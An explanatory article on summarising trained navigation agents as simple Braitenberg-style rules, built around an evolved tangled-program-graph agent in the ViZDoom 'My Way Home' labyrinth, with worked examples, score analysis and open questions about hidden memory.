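# Describing learned navigation policies by simple behavioural rules read from their paths

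## What does it mean to describe an agent as a Braitenberg vehicle?

A Braitenberg vehicle is an imagined machine whose sensors drive its motors directly, yet whose movements look purposeful. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg introduced a series of them in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. Researchers have borrowed the idea to summarise the behaviour of agents trained to navigate rooms and mazes. They look at an agent's recorded paths and write down a few links between what it senses and how it moves, as though it were one of these machines.

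A simulated agent might start in the middle of a room and move forward with a slight, steady turn to the right, tracing a wide curve until it reaches a wall. It then follows the wall at a roughly constant distance, turns at the corner, and continues along the next wall. An observer could summarise this as "Curve right until a wall is near, then follow it, turning at corners." The curving movement is called *arcing*, and the movement along the wall is called *wall-following*. The summary is a *behavioural rule*, a short statement of what the agent does in which circumstances, inferred from its paths. Observers have inferred a similar rule for an agent trained in "My Way Home", a map for the video game Doom that *RIDE* (2020) describes as nine rooms connected by corridors.

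### Policies, paths and what the agent can observe

A *policy* is the learned mapping from what an agent observes (and remembers, if it has memory) to its next action. An *observation* is what the agent's sensors receive at one moment. The mazes in *Approximate Bayesian inference in spatial environments* (2018) run in ViZDoom, a research simulator based on Doom. There, each observation is a 32-by-24-pixel greyscale image of the player's view, and the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. The agent's *pose* is its position and heading, given by two coordinates and an angle. A *trajectory*, or path, is the recorded sequence of positions, headings, observations and actions in one run.

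The observer normally has the agent's pose at every step, while the agent often has only the image. This is called *partial observability*, meaning that the current observation does not reveal the whole state of the world. For example, two corridors may produce the same image although only one leads to the goal. In the ViZDoom task of *DRLViz* (2019), a study of memory in trained agents, the agent must collect four items in a fixed order with a 90-degree field of view and no map, so it has to retain some of what it saw earlier.

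A *reactive policy* has no memory, and its action depends only on the current observation. In two corridors that look identical, it must choose its action with the same probabilities, whereas a policy with memory can go left the first time and right the second. Reactive control can still do more than one might expect. LibreTexts' *Reorientation without Representation* describes robots with no internal model that manage the reorientation task, in which an animal or robot must find a place in an enclosure again after losing its bearings.

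Braitenberg's later vehicles have memory and even foresight, but comparisons with navigation agents almost always refer to the early, reactive ones. Applied strictly, the label therefore implies that the agent's behaviour does not depend on memory. A rule such as "curve until a wall is near, then follow it" sounds as if the agent must remember which stage it is in, but a reactive policy can produce this behaviour as long as the wall stays in view.

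### Four ways to wire two sensors to two wheels

Vehicles 2 and 3 have a sensor at each front corner, a rear wheel on each side, and one wire from each sensor to one wheel. The builder chooses whether the wires connect each sensor to the wheel on its own side or the opposite side, and whether they are excitatory (a stronger stimulus makes the wheel turn faster) or inhibitory (a stronger stimulus slows it).

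The wheel speeds fix the motion. With vL and vR for the speeds of the left and right wheels and b for the distance between the wheels, the forward speed v and the turning rate w are

v = (vL + vR)/2  
w = (vR − vL)/b

The vehicle moves in a straight line when both wheels have the same speed. If the right wheel is faster, w is positive and the vehicle turns left, because the faster wheel travels round the outside of the bend.

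*Reinforcement Learning for Bio-Inspired Target Seeking* (Gillespie, Rañó and colleagues, 2017) simulates a light whose intensity at distance d is S = 4/(1 + 0.25d²), which we can use to work through one step numerically. In this example, the light is at the origin and the vehicle is heading along the x-axis. The midpoint between its sensors is at x = −2, y = −0.5, so the light is ahead and a little to the left. The sensors are one unit apart, and so are the wheels, so b = 1. The left sensor is 2 units from the light and reads 4/(1 + 1) = 2.00. The right sensor is √5 units away and reads 4/(1 + 1.25) = 1.78.

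Vehicle 3a has same-side, inhibitory wires. Gillespie and colleagues require that its wheels never run backwards, that they slow as the stimulus grows, and that they stop at the source. Setting wheel speed to 4 − S satisfies these conditions. The left wheel then runs at 2.00 and the right at 2.22, which gives v = 2.11 and w = 0.22 radians per unit of time. Over a time step of 0.05, as in those simulations, the vehicle advances about 0.11 units and turns about 0.6 degrees to the left, towards the light. The new pose gives new sensor readings and therefore new wheel speeds, and repeating this step many times produces a path.

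The other three wirings, at the same pose, come out as follows. For the excitatory vehicles the wheel speed simply equals the reading.

| Vehicle | Wires | vL | vR | v | w | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | same side, excitatory | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.89 | −0.22 | away from the light |
| 2b | crossed, excitatory | 1.78 | 2.00 | 1.89 | +0.22 | towards the light |
| 3a | same side, inhibitory | 2.00 | 2.22 | 2.11 | +0.22 | towards the light |
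| 3b | crossed, inhibitory | 2.22 | 2.00 | 2.11 | −0.22 | away from the light |

Vehicles 2b and 3a turn at the same rate here, but 2b accelerates as it nears the light, while 3a slows down and can come to rest. Braitenberg gave the machines psychological names based on such differences. According to *Virtual Vehicles* (2020), 2a is a "coward" that avoids illuminated areas, and 2b is "aggressive" and drives at the light until it hits it. Vehicle 3a shows "love", and 3b, which turns away and speeds up as it leaves, is an "explorer". The names are partly a joke, but they also show that observers will start to attribute motives to a machine with very little wiring.

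Even for a machine this simple, a one-line rule such as "3a drives to the light" has exceptions. Pequeño-Zurro, Shaikh and Rañó (2019), in *Temporal changes in stimulus perception improve bio-inspired source seeking*, point out that a vehicle lined up exactly with the source travels straight towards it or away from it. If a 3a vehicle faces directly away from a round patch of light, it drives away from the light, because both sensors read the same value and the wheels turn at the same speed.

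A second exception, from Gillespie and colleagues, involves learning. They kept the 3a wiring but used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to increase a reward, to find the function from sensor reading to wheel speed. The reward was the sum of the two readings. In nine of ten training runs the vehicle learned to approach the light, but its stopping distance varied between runs. One learned function reached zero where the stimulus was 3, which by the formula above is about 1.15 units short of the source. "Drives to the light" is therefore wrong about where the vehicle stops, although it gives the right direction. The simulations also started every vehicle with the light within 90 degrees of straight ahead, so their paths could not have shown the vehicle that drives off the other way.

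### Uphill analysis and downhill invention

In this example the researchers knew the wiring because they had chosen it. Someone who has only the paths is in a worse position, and Braitenberg called this difference the law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention" (later writers often replace "invention" with "synthesis"). Shalizi's review of Braitenberg's book, *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, explains that designing a mechanism to do something is easier than working out how nature does it. Braitenberg's reason was that analysis is a form of induction and requires a search for the way, while invention proceeds from known parts. He also claimed, in a passage quoted in *From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson, 2010), that "when we analyze a mechanism, we tend to overestimate its complexity".

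Dawson and colleagues illustrate this with a looping line drawn by a pen attached to a wandering LEGO robot. An analyst could try to reproduce the line by programming a drawing turtle with instructions for how far to move, how much to turn and when to lower the pen. After correcting each mismatch, the analyst would have a long program in which every bend came from the turtle's own instructions. The robot was a version of vehicle 2, with two light sensors controlling two motors, and its path bent because it was following a moving light.

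Researchers studying crickets had proposed more machinery than the behaviour required. Female crickets walk towards a male's song, but do so poorly if its rhythm is wrong, so researchers typically assumed that one mechanism located the song and another analysed it. Barbara Webb and her colleagues built a robot with four artificial neurons, two for hearing and two for steering, and no separate analyser. The robot found the song, did worse when the interval between syllables changed, and could pick one song out of several. Its selectivity came from the timing of the circuit. This shows that the crickets' behaviour was weaker evidence for a separate song analyser than researchers had thought, though it does not establish that crickets work the same way as the robot.

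In both examples, the builders could open the machine and look at its mechanism. The makers of a trained neural network can also inspect its mechanism, down to the last weight, but it came from training rather than from their own design. They still have to work out how it produces the behaviour, which is the kind of task Braitenberg called uphill analysis.

### The ant, the beach and the frame of reference

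In 1969, Herbert Simon used the example of an ant to explain why analysis would overestimate complexity. In the chapter *The Psychology of Thinking*, he sketches an ant's irregular path across a beach and shows the unlabelled sketch to a friend, who might take it for the track of a skier or of a sailing boat tacking upwind. The path is hard to describe, but Simon attributes its complexity to the surface of the beach. He then imagines an ant-sized automaton with a few rules (climb a steep slope obliquely, detour round an obstacle too big to cross) and asks how different its behaviour would be from the ant's.

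Those are behavioural rules in the sense used here. Simon called the ant's simplicity an empirical hypothesis, to be tested by whether simple properties account for its behaviour in the given environment or similar ones. He also held that whether the hypothesis holds does not depend on how complicated the ant is at the level of cells. That is the best justification for describing a network of a million weights in one sentence, because a network with intricate weights may still behave simply. But the justification covers only environments like those already observed, and it is weaker for agents with memory. When Simon extended the hypothesis to human beings, he proposed counting the contents of memory as part of the environment. Doing the same for a navigation agent would set aside the disputed question of whether the agent stores anything about where it has been.

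The confusion that Simon's friend might fall into later became known as the *frame-of-reference problem*. Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, distinguished a robot designer's preconceptions, the dynamics of the robot's interaction with its environment, and an observer's theories about patterns in the robot's behaviour. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier developed the problem in a 1999 textbook, and the lecture notes *Artificial Life* (Pfeifer, Kunz and colleagues, 2001) summarise their version in three points. An observer's description must not be mistaken for the mechanism inside the agent. The internal mechanism alone cannot explain behaviour, because behaviour always results from agent and environment together. The mechanism can also be simpler or more complex than the behaviour it helps produce.

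The lecture notes illustrate this with an experiment by Maris and te Boekhorst, who put a few small robots, typically three to five, in an arena with scattered cubes. Each robot had infrared sensors at the front left and front right, with a range of about five centimetres, and one control rule: turn a little away from the side where a sensor responds. Over time the cubes collected in a few heaps, with some left along the walls. People who watch this say the robots are "cleaning up", which is a fair *description* from the observer's side. The *mechanism* is obstacle avoidance, and nothing in the program corresponds to a heap. When a robot meets a cube head-on, neither sensor detects it, so the robot pushes the cube along until a second cube triggers a sensor at the side. The robot then turns away and leaves the two cubes together. The heaping is the *behaviour*, and it depends on the cubes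 and the placement of the sensors as much as on the control rule.

The same distinctions apply to the agent in the room. "Follows walls" describes its path. The policy producing that path might link the nearness of a wall to steering, or it might work quite differently. The path also depends on the walls, since the same policy might make the agent move in circles in an open field.

The last part of the frame-of-reference problem matters more for trained networks than Braitenberg's warning does. He worried that observers who see a complicated path will imagine complicated machinery. Someone who infers a short rule from a simple path risks the opposite mistake of assuming that the machinery is as simple as the rule.

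### What a behavioural rule is for

People write such rules partly to predict what a policy will do. Given a floor plan and a starting pose, a person can use "curve right, then follow the wall" to sketch the next stretch of path without running the network. The measure of success is *fidelity*, which is how closely the rule reproduces the policy's actions, paths or outcomes. A rule can have high fidelity on outcomes, correctly predicting which runs reach the goal, but low fidelity on actions, so a claim of fidelity means little unless the reader knows which was measured.

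Rules also make agents easier to compare. Comparing two networks weight by weight isn't useful if they started training from different random weights, but their paths may clearly show that one keeps walls on its left and the other on its right, or that one has stopped hugging walls after further training.

Debugging is the most demanding use of a rule. If an agent follows walls, a free-standing pillar is an obvious place to look for trouble, because the agent may circle it until time runs out. That would be a *stuck state*, a pose or closed loop of poses that the agent does not leave before the run ends. The rule helps the engineer find the fault, but repairing it requires knowing what causes the circling. Finding the cause requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the surroundings, the observation or the agent's internals, made to test a claim about cause. For example, the engineer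 might remove the pillar from the image while leaving it in the room, and see whether the agent still turns. A rule with perfect fidelity on the recorded paths can fail such a test, because a stored map or a plan could have produced the same paths.

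## What rule was read off the agent in the "My Way Home" labyrinth?

In *Emergent Braitenberg-style Behaviours for Navigating the ViZDoom 'My Way Home' Labyrinth*, Bayer, Smith and Heywood (2024) evolved small programs that steer through the labyrinth without memory. They then studied the resulting agent's paths to work out how it did so.

Neural networks that solve this task usually have memory. Bayer and colleagues cite two standard training methods that succeed when the network contains gated recurrent units, which carry information from one step to the next, and fail when those units are disabled. They hypothesised, however, that a few simple reactive behaviours are enough without memory.

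### The task and its scoring

According to the study, the labyrinth has eight rooms and ten corridors, with a green vest at a fixed place. Each room has its own colours and textures, while the corridors all look alike. The agent receives a first-person image of 160 by 120 pixels, and at each step it moves forward, turns left or turns right. A run starts at a random place with a random heading and ends when the agent reaches the vest or after 2,100 steps.

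The agent loses 0.0001 points at every step and gains 1 point for reaching the vest, so a run that reaches the vest after T steps scores 1 − 0.0001T. The score is 0.997 after 30 steps and about 0.79 if the agent reaches the vest just before time runs out. A run that never reaches it scores −0.21.

The layout and the position of the vest are the same in training and testing, so an agent does not need to generalise to new layouts, as *RIDE* points out about its own version of the task. A high score means that the policy can reach the vest from many starting poses in one familiar labyrinth.

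### How a tangled program graph chooses an action

The policy is a *tangled program graph* (TPG), a network of short programs built by genetic programming, which creates programs by random variation and selection. Each program has at most 128 instructions, which change the numbers stored in up to eight registers. An instruction adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides, using either another register or the value of a single pixel.

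Here is a made-up program with two instructions, where R[0] is the first register and s[n] is the value of pixel n:

R[0] ← R[0] + s[9610]  
R[0] ← R[0] − s[9750]

If we number the pixels row by row from zero, both of these lie in a row halfway down the image, one near the left edge and the other near the right. With R[0] starting at zero, the program computes the difference in brightness between the two sides of the view. This is much like comparing the two sensors of a Braitenberg vehicle, except that evolution chooses the positions of the "sensors", which Braitenberg set himself.

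In the 2024 study the programs work in pairs. A *context program* computes a bid, which determines whether its partner gets to act, and an *action program* gives a score to each of the three actions. Two to four such pairs form a team. A decision then goes as follows:

1. The root team, where every decision starts, runs all its context programs on the current image.
2. The pair whose context program leaves the highest number in R[0] wins.
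3. If the winning pair has an action program, that program runs on the same image, and the agent takes the action with the highest score.
4. If the winning pair has a pointer to another team in place of an action program, the other team repeats the process on the same image.

Suppose the left pixel in the example has the value 180 and the right pixel 60, so the program bids 120, and the only other context program in the team bids 90. The first pair wins. Its action program gives 40 to moving forward, −10 to turning left and 75 to turning right, so the agent turns right. The turn changes the image and therefore the bids, so at the next step the other pair may win and move the agent forward. The apparently smooth curve in the recorded path is a series of these separate forward steps and right turns.

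Older versions of TPG used simpler programs. In *Scaling Tangled Program Graphs to Visual Reinforcement Learning in ViZDoom* (Smith and Heywood, 2018), each program had a single fixed action, such as "turn left", which the agent carried out whenever that program won. The 2018 version also prevented endless loops between teams. If the winning program pointed to a team that had already run on the current image, the graph used the runner-up instead. Because every team also had to contain at least one program with its own action, the search always ended.

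The same group had also worked on TPG agents with memory for navigation in ViZDoom. Bayer and colleagues deliberately left memory out, so their agent's policy is reactive.

### How evolution builds the graph

Training begins with random programs. The population holds 120 teams, and each agent's fitness is its average score over five runs. After each generation, the algorithm deletes the worst half of the agents, along with any program pairs that no surviving team uses. It then copies some of the survivors, recombines the copies and mutates them. Because fitness depends on the score for a whole run, a program can survive even if it temporarily leads the agent away from the vest, as long as the agent eventually reaches it.

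For the first 500 generations, every agent is a single team. For the next 500, a mutation can also replace an action program with a pointer to another team, which then becomes part of a larger graph. Kelly, Smith and Heywood (2019) explain in *Emergent Policy Discovery for Visual Reinforcement Learning through Tangled Program Graphs* that the graphs' growth is limited because each new graph competes with the simpler parent it was copied from, so the extra complexity survives only if it improves the score.

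Bayer and colleagues ran the procedure five times and took the best agent, or champion, from each run. The champions averaged 3.4 teams and 13.6 program pairs, though their sizes varied widely. A context program read about 36 pixels and an action program about 28. For comparison, the 2018 agents had to handle ten ViZDoom tasks at once, and Bayer and colleagues say the resulting solution used about 11,000 pixels and more than 17,000 instructions.

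According to the study, each program reads at most 0.2% of the image and each decision at most 0.8%. The second figure matches the four context programs of one full team. It looks slightly low for a decision that passes through two full teams, because eight context programs and one action program would read about 317 pixels, or 1.7% of the image, if none of their pixels overlapped. A later conference version with the same title (Bayer, Smith and Heywood, 2025) gives the share as less than 2.5%, which is fewer than 480 of the 19,200 pixels.

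The champion that the study analyses has two teams of four pairs each. In the root team, two pairs have action programs and the other two point to the second team, where all four pairs have action programs. The policy therefore switches between at most six action programs. It may use fewer, because the researchers did not remove pairs that never win a bid.

### How often the agent reached the vest

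The test had 100 runs from each of 17 rooms and corridors, with varying headings. For comparison, the researchers trained a *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The DQN received the last five frames together but had no other memory.

| Agent | Average score | Median | Best | Worst | Success rate implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPG | 0.561 | 0.867 | 0.997 | −0.21 | 64–77% |
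| DQN | −0.094 | −0.21 | 0.994 | −0.21 | 10–12% |

The last column is not in the study, but it follows from the scoring. Let p be the share of runs that succeed and s the average score of the successful ones. Since every failure scores −0.21,

average = p × s − 0.21 × (1 − p)

and so

p = (average + 0.21) / (s + 0.21)

For the TPG agent, the numerator is 0.771. If every success came at the last moment, s would be 0.79 and p 77%. If every success were as fast as the best run, s would be 0.997 and p 64%.

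The median narrows this range. It implies that half the runs scored at least 0.867 and the other half at most 0.867. To get the highest possible success rate, we give the successful runs the lowest scores this allows, which are 0.867 in the top half and 0.79 in the bottom half:

0.5 × 0.867 + (p − 0.5) × 0.79 − 0.21 × (1 − p) = 0.561

This gives p = 73%. The highest scores allowed, 0.997 and 0.867, give p = 66%. The agent therefore reached the vest in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its runs.

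The agent was slow. A score of 0.867 corresponds to 1,330 steps, whereas *RIDE* gives the shortest route from one distant room as 270 steps. The two studies may not use steps of the same length, but a gap this large suggests that the agent often takes a roundabout route.

The DQN succeeded consistently only from places 25 and 26, the two starting places nearest the vest, where it can see the vest. Two places out of 17 is 11.8%, close to the success rate implied by its average score. Surprisingly, the TPG agent showed almost the opposite pattern. At least three-quarters of its runs succeeded from each of places 10 to 22, and its results were especially consistent from 10 to 15, where it still had much of the labyrinth to cross. Its median score was negative only from room 24 and corridor 25, which are close to the vest.

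The comparison is limited evidence about how evolution compares with deep learning, because the DQN used the settings from an example script that comes with ViZDoom, and networks with memory are known to solve the task. The comparison was meant to confirm that the labyrinth is hard for a network without memory, and it did. The odd pattern across rooms is more useful for understanding the TPG agent, because an agent that simply headed for the vest would do better when it started nearby.

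### From overlaid paths to a rule

To find out what the agent was doing, Bayer and colleagues overlaid its 100 paths from a given starting place, coloured from red at the start to blue at the end. Each run began in the centre of the room or corridor with a random heading. They discuss three starting places in detail.

From corridor 25, the second-to-last corridor before the vest, the agent follows the wall out to the north or south, depending on its initial heading. It then keeps to the same side of the next room and uses the walls to turn around. It leaves through a different corridor or the one it came in through, this time along the opposite side.

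From room 22, the agent again keeps to particular sides of the corridors, and each corridor lines it up with a particular side of the next room. It eventually returns to room 22 from the west, in position to leave by the eastern exit. In most runs it then enters corridor 23 on a line that takes it to the vest. The same habits are even clearer in the paths from room 15, where many runs merge into the same few tracks.

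This helps to explain why the agent does better from far away. It meets more walls on the way, and each encounter removes some of the variation in its heading, so it usually reaches corridor 23 in a good pose. An agent that starts in corridor 25 has not been through this process. Much of the agent's apparent skill comes from its surroundings, as with Simon's ant.

The overlaid paths show habits, but the labyrinth's walls and doorways interrupt the agent so often that it is hard to see how it would move uninterrupted. The researchers therefore released it in the centre of a single empty room, 1,000 units on each side and about as large as the whole labyrinth. The room had the textures of the corridors but no exits and no vest, and the agent had not trained in it. The agent moved in a slow arc until it met a wall, turned to run alongside it, set off on another slow arc to the next wall, and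 then repeated the sequence.

The researchers repeated the test with the textures of each original room to check whether the agent was just responding to corridor textures. Each room in the labyrinth looks different, so even a policy without memory could behave differently in each one. The agent behaved in much the same way with all the textures except those of room 24.

Room 24 lies between corridors 23 and 25, and the agent normally enters it from corridor 23 along a particular line. When placed in the centre of an empty room with the same textures, the agent moved as though it had just come in along that line. Bayer and colleagues suggest that evolution favoured this behaviour because most starting places are "upstream" of room 24, so a response that works for an agent arriving from corridor 23 raises the average score even if it fails when the agent starts in the middle of the room. This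 fits the poor results from room 24 in the main test.

From these observations they arrived at the following rule:

- From any starting pose, move in a slow clockwise arc.
- On meeting a wall, turn parallel to it, in the direction of approach.
- Start the slow clockwise arc again.

They add that the rule leaves out some of what happens at corridor exits and in corners. They derived it by eye from the plotted paths of one champion and did not measure how closely it matches that agent's behaviour.

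The rule has no separate instruction to follow walls. According to the study, whether the agent leaves the wall or appears to follow it depends on how much wall remains ahead. Some geometry shows why. Suppose the agent is running alongside a wall on its left and begins a right-hand arc of radius r. After it has travelled a distance d in the direction of the wall, the gap between them has grown by

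r − √(r² − d²)

With an illustrative radius of 500 units, the gap is only about 10 units after 100 units of travel, but it is 200 units after 400. In a small room, the agent reaches the next corner while it is still close to the wall, so it appears to follow walls. In the large room, the same movement carries it visibly away from the wall. If the wall were on the agent's right, the arc would keep pressing the agent against it, which would also look like wall-following. The large room was a good choice because the paths through the labyrinth alone could not easily have shown whether the agent was following walls or moving in an arc.

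In the empty room, the DQN instead wandered until it met a wall and then stayed close to it. Bayer and colleagues describe its strategy in the labyrinth as heading for the vest when it is in view, and without a vest its search had no clear structure. The DQN's behaviour in the empty room sounds at least as much like a simple Braitenberg-style rule as the TPG agent's does, but the DQN seldom reached the vest, while the TPG agent usually did. Because "it finds a wall and follows it" could describe both agents, the TPG agent's rule should also mention that it leaves the wall again on a clockwise arc.

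### Why the policy may have turned out so simple

Bayer and colleagues attribute the simplicity mainly to the restrictions they placed on TPG. The programs can only do arithmetic on a few individual pixels. They lack convolution, which most vision networks use to detect a pattern anywhere in an image by sliding small filters across it. Without it, searching the view for a green vest is difficult, and evolving agents gain more from using walls and corridors. The researchers also kept the graphs small. In the 2025 version, they also attribute the simplicity to the way TPG always splits behaviour into contexts and the actions that go with them.

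They also explain why earlier TPG research had not found such a rule. Most of the earlier agents had to learn several unrelated tasks at once, which made them large. One previous study did evolve small agents on single ViZDoom tasks, but it was affected by a fault in the simulator, which did not choose starting places with equal probability under Windows. The explanation is plausible because the agent's odd behaviour in room 24 also seems to depend on where runs usually start.

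The experiments do not show which restriction matters most. TPG and the DQN differ in how they process the image, in size, and in how they learn from rewards, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of convolution or any other single difference. Adding convolution to TPG and changing nothing else would be a more direct test.

There is some evidence that the restrictions hurt performance on other tasks. The master's thesis *Evaluating Simple Reactive Agents in Visual Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Bayer, 2023) compared TPG and a DQN on the labyrinth and on an aiming task in which the agent can see everything it needs. Only TPG found a general policy for the labyrinth, but it was relatively poor at aiming, where the DQN did very well. Bayer attributes the difference partly to how the two methods build features from the image and partly to how they work out which decisions earned the reward.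 A slow arc and a few dozen pixels per program seem well suited to finding a way through rooms, but would not obviously help with hitting a target.

There has been little follow-up work. *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Malcolm Heywood*, which Langdon maintains, runs into 2026 and lists no labyrinth study after the 2025 version. Smith and Heywood's later work on agent behaviour concerns Dota 2, a multiplayer battle game. *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026) extends TPG to actions that take continuous values, with one stage of learning for individual behaviours and another for combining them, but it does not re-examine the labyrinth agent. There is no known replication by another group.

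Bayer and colleagues left open whether similar rules would emerge in labyrinths with rooms of unequal size, rooms with a different number of sides, or off-centre doorways. Off-centre doorways could matter a good deal to an agent that relies on each wall to line it up with the next exit.

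## What does that rule leave out?

Bayer and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't cover what the agent does on leaving a corridor, where there is no wall to follow, or how it avoids getting stuck in corners. They briefly describe how the agent seems to handle each situation, but both descriptions make the rule longer and raise the question of whether the agent really has no memory.

### Corridor exits and corners

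Every arc in the rule is clockwise, so an agent coming out of a corridor should always drift towards the right-hand side of the next room. According to Bayer and colleagues, the agent instead appears to alternate, curving left if it curved right last time.

In their conclusion, they describe the alternation more broadly, as something the agent does after following a wall. The large empty room has walls but no corridors, so every arc there should be clockwise if only corridor exits trigger the change, whereas clockwise and anticlockwise arcs should alternate if following any wall triggers it. Their account of the empty room fits the narrower version better, since they describe the agent returning to a clockwise arc after each wall, but they don't count the arcs in each direction.

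The rule can fail in corners because it has the agent turn parallel to a wall "in the direction of approach". An agent that meets a wall at 60 degrees can turn by 60 degrees and keep going in roughly the same direction. In a corner, the agent is already running along one wall and meets the next almost head-on, so a slight change in its heading decides which way it turns. If the first wall is on its left, the clockwise arc makes it veer right, away from the corner, and it continues along the second wall. If the first wall is on its right, the same arc makes it veer towards the corner, so an agent that applied the rule literally would turn into the corner and could stay there.

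The real agent gets out in one of two ways. It turns 90 degrees and follows the next wall, or it turns 180 degrees and goes back along the same wall. Bayer and colleagues report that it alternates between these as well. With both additions, the rule becomes:

- From any starting pose, move in a slow clockwise arc.
- On meeting a wall, turn parallel to it, in the direction of approach, and then start another slow arc.
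- On leaving a corridor, curve in the opposite direction to last time.
- In a corner, either turn 90 degrees and follow the next wall or turn 180 degrees and go back, whichever you did not do last time.

A person could follow the first two lines by looking only at the current view. The other two also require them to remember the direction of the last arc and the last turn in a corner.

### Room 24 and the failures near the vest

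The rule needs a separate line for room 24, where the agent moves as though it had just come in from corridor 23. The other lines refer to walls, corridors and corners, which appear on a floor plan. The behaviour in room 24 depends on the room's colours and textures, so it can't be predicted from a floor plan.

The median scores from room 24 and corridor 25 are negative, which means that more than half of the runs from each place failed. These failures were avoidable. The DQN consistently reached the vest from corridor 25, so the view from there contains enough information to reach it.

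This weakness could persist because evolution selected agents by their average score. Room 24 is one of 17 equally likely starting places. Suppose a mutation turned every failure from room 24 into a success but made the agent less reliable elsewhere. If a success is worth about the same from any starting place, the average improves only if the success rate across the other 16 places falls by less than one-sixteenth, or about 6 percentage points. That margin is small given that many runs from those places also pass through room 24, where the mutation would change the agent's behaviour.

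Selection was also noisy because each fitness score came from only five runs. The chance that none of the five runs started in room 24 is (16/17)⁵, or about 74%. The chance that none started in either room 24 or corridor 25 is (15/17)⁵, or about 53%, so an agent that failed only from these two places would have lost no fitness in about half of all assessments.

A reactive policy could in principle have handled both cases in room 24, because an agent in the centre of the room usually sees a different image from one coming through the doorway. But there was little selection pressure for a second response. This supports Bayer and colleagues' explanation for room 24, though they did not test it, for example by evolving new agents with more starts in that room.

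The two bad starting places also account for less than half of the failures, even if every run from them failed. About 12% of the test runs began there, while the agent's average and median scores imply that between 27% and 34% of all runs failed. The study does not describe the other failures separately, so it is unclear whether the agent was going round in circles or had run out of time on a long detour.

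### How could an agent without memory alternate?

An agent that does the opposite of what it did last time seems to need a record of what it did. Bayer and colleagues did not give their agent *indexed memory*, a separate store that programs can write to and read from later. The record could therefore be only in the agent's surroundings or in the registers where its programs do their arithmetic.

At corridor exits, the agent's position could indicate which way it last curved, so it may not need to remember. An agent that always curves away from the nearer wall as it leaves a corridor could alternate its arcs while responding only to the current view. If it leaves along the left wall, it curves right, which carries it across the room to the right-hand wall of the next corridor. It then leaves along that wall and curves left. This mechanism is hypothetical, but it would fit the agent's habit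 of keeping to particular sides of the corridors and rooms.

Corners are harder to explain this way. Suppose the agent has a wall on its right and makes a 90-degree turn in a corner. The new wall is also on its right. At the next corner it should turn 180 degrees, but the wall is still on its right, so the side alone cannot determine which turn to make. Something else in the view would have to differ, such as the agent's distance from the wall, its angle of approach or the colours of the room.

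The registers may instead keep their values from one image to the next. For example, a program might add the difference in brightness between two pixels to its first register, which starts at zero. If the difference is 120 in the first image, 120 in the second and −50 in the third, the program bids 120, 120 and −50 when the software clears the registers before each image. When the software does not clear them, the program bids the running totals, which are 120, 240 and 190. Against a rival that always bids 90, the program loses on the third image if the registers are cleared and wins if they are not. If the registers keep their values, the agent's action would depend on what it had seen earlier, so it would have hidden memory.

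The available descriptions of TPG do not settle the matter. In their tutorial, Kelly and colleagues explain that the software resets its markers against endless loops before every decision, but they do not mention clearing the registers. They list how to introduce memory as an open question for future work, which suggests that they thought their agents had none. In linear genetic programming, the family of methods these programs belong to, registers are usually reset each time a program runs.

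However, at least one version of TPG does not follow this practice. *Tangled Program Graphs with Indexed Memory in Control Tasks* (Djavaherpour, Naqvi and Kelly) describes the registers as "stateful" and as a simple form of memory. It used PyTPG, a Python implementation. The 2024 labyrinth study does not name its implementation, which may not be PyTPG. *Real Valued Actions In Tangled Program Graphs* (Amaral, Bayer and colleagues, 2021) used PyTPG for a walking task but a separate Java implementation for several ViZDoom tasks.

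The quickest way to find out would be to check the source code. Djavaherpour and colleagues also ran a suitable experiment, a control in which they removed the indexed memory and set all of an agent's registers to zero at every time step. This version performed worst on three balancing and swinging tasks in which the agent could not observe velocities. Because the control removed both kinds of memory at once, it does not show how much the registers contributed.

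For the labyrinth, researchers could run the finished champion twice from each of several starting poses, once with the registers cleared at every step and once with the software unchanged. The champion always takes the action with the highest score, so if the simulator also behaves identically in both runs, any difference between the paths must come from the registers. If the paths are the same, the alternation comes from the view.

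If the paths differ, the registers affect the agent's path, though they may not be what makes it alternate. A second test could then bring the agent to exactly the same pose at a corridor exit, once after a left-hand arc and once after a right-hand arc, so that the image is the same both times. Without hidden memory, the agent would have to choose the same action each time, but if it remembered its last arc, it could choose differently.

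Bayer and colleagues say only that alternation "appears" to be how the agent deals with corridor exits, and they do not report how often it occurs, so the turns are worth counting first. The agent might instead curve left from some exits and right from others, which could look like alternation on a plot of overlaid paths. If the agent does use its registers as memory, it is not strictly reactive, and the comparison with Braitenberg's early vehicles is weaker.

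### What the study did not test

The 2024 study did not code the rule and run it in the agent's place. Doing so would require filling in missing details, including the radius of the arc and how close the agent must be to a wall before it turns. It would also show whether the three-line version really gets stuck in corners and whether it reaches the vest as often as the agent does. The study gives no score for how well the rule matches the agent's actions or paths, so there is no figure for how much the additional lines improve the match.

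The rule also comes from only one of the five champions. The other four, which differed considerably in size, may have navigated by different rules. The plotted runs all began in the centre of a room or corridor. The agent passed through many other poses along the way, but "from any starting pose" is still a broader claim than these starts can support.

Bayer and colleagues also did not read the evolved programs to check that they implement the rule. Doing so would be laborious but possible, because the champion's eight context programs and six action programs contain at most 1,792 instructions in total. Some of the programs may never affect the agent's behaviour, and researchers could discard these first. Similarly, in their walking task, Amaral and colleagues periodically removed programs that an agent never used.

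The same research group, Kelly and colleagues, had already mapped the pixels that each team in a larger TPG agent read to reach a decision about a single image from a ViZDoom shooting task. The root team sampled the whole view, the next team concentrated on the status bar at the bottom of the screen, and a third on the area around the weapon. A similar map for the labyrinth champion could show whether it compares the left and right sides of the view when it meets a wall. Researchers would still have to read the instructions to learn what it does with those pixels.

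The open questions about rooms of other shapes and off-centre doorways also affect the additions to the rule. In a regular hexagonal room, an agent following the wall has to turn only 60 degrees at each corner, so the choice between 90 and 180 degrees would no longer make sense. One test would be to see how the existing champion behaves in such a room, and another would be to see whether agents that evolve there arrive at a similar rule. Bayer and colleagues are mainly interested in the second, but the first would take less work and would show how far the present rule extends.

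### Where the rule still works

The core of the rule, the pattern of arc, wall and arc, also appeared in unfamiliar empty rooms with every set of textures except those of room 24, so the agent was not just retracing a familiar route.

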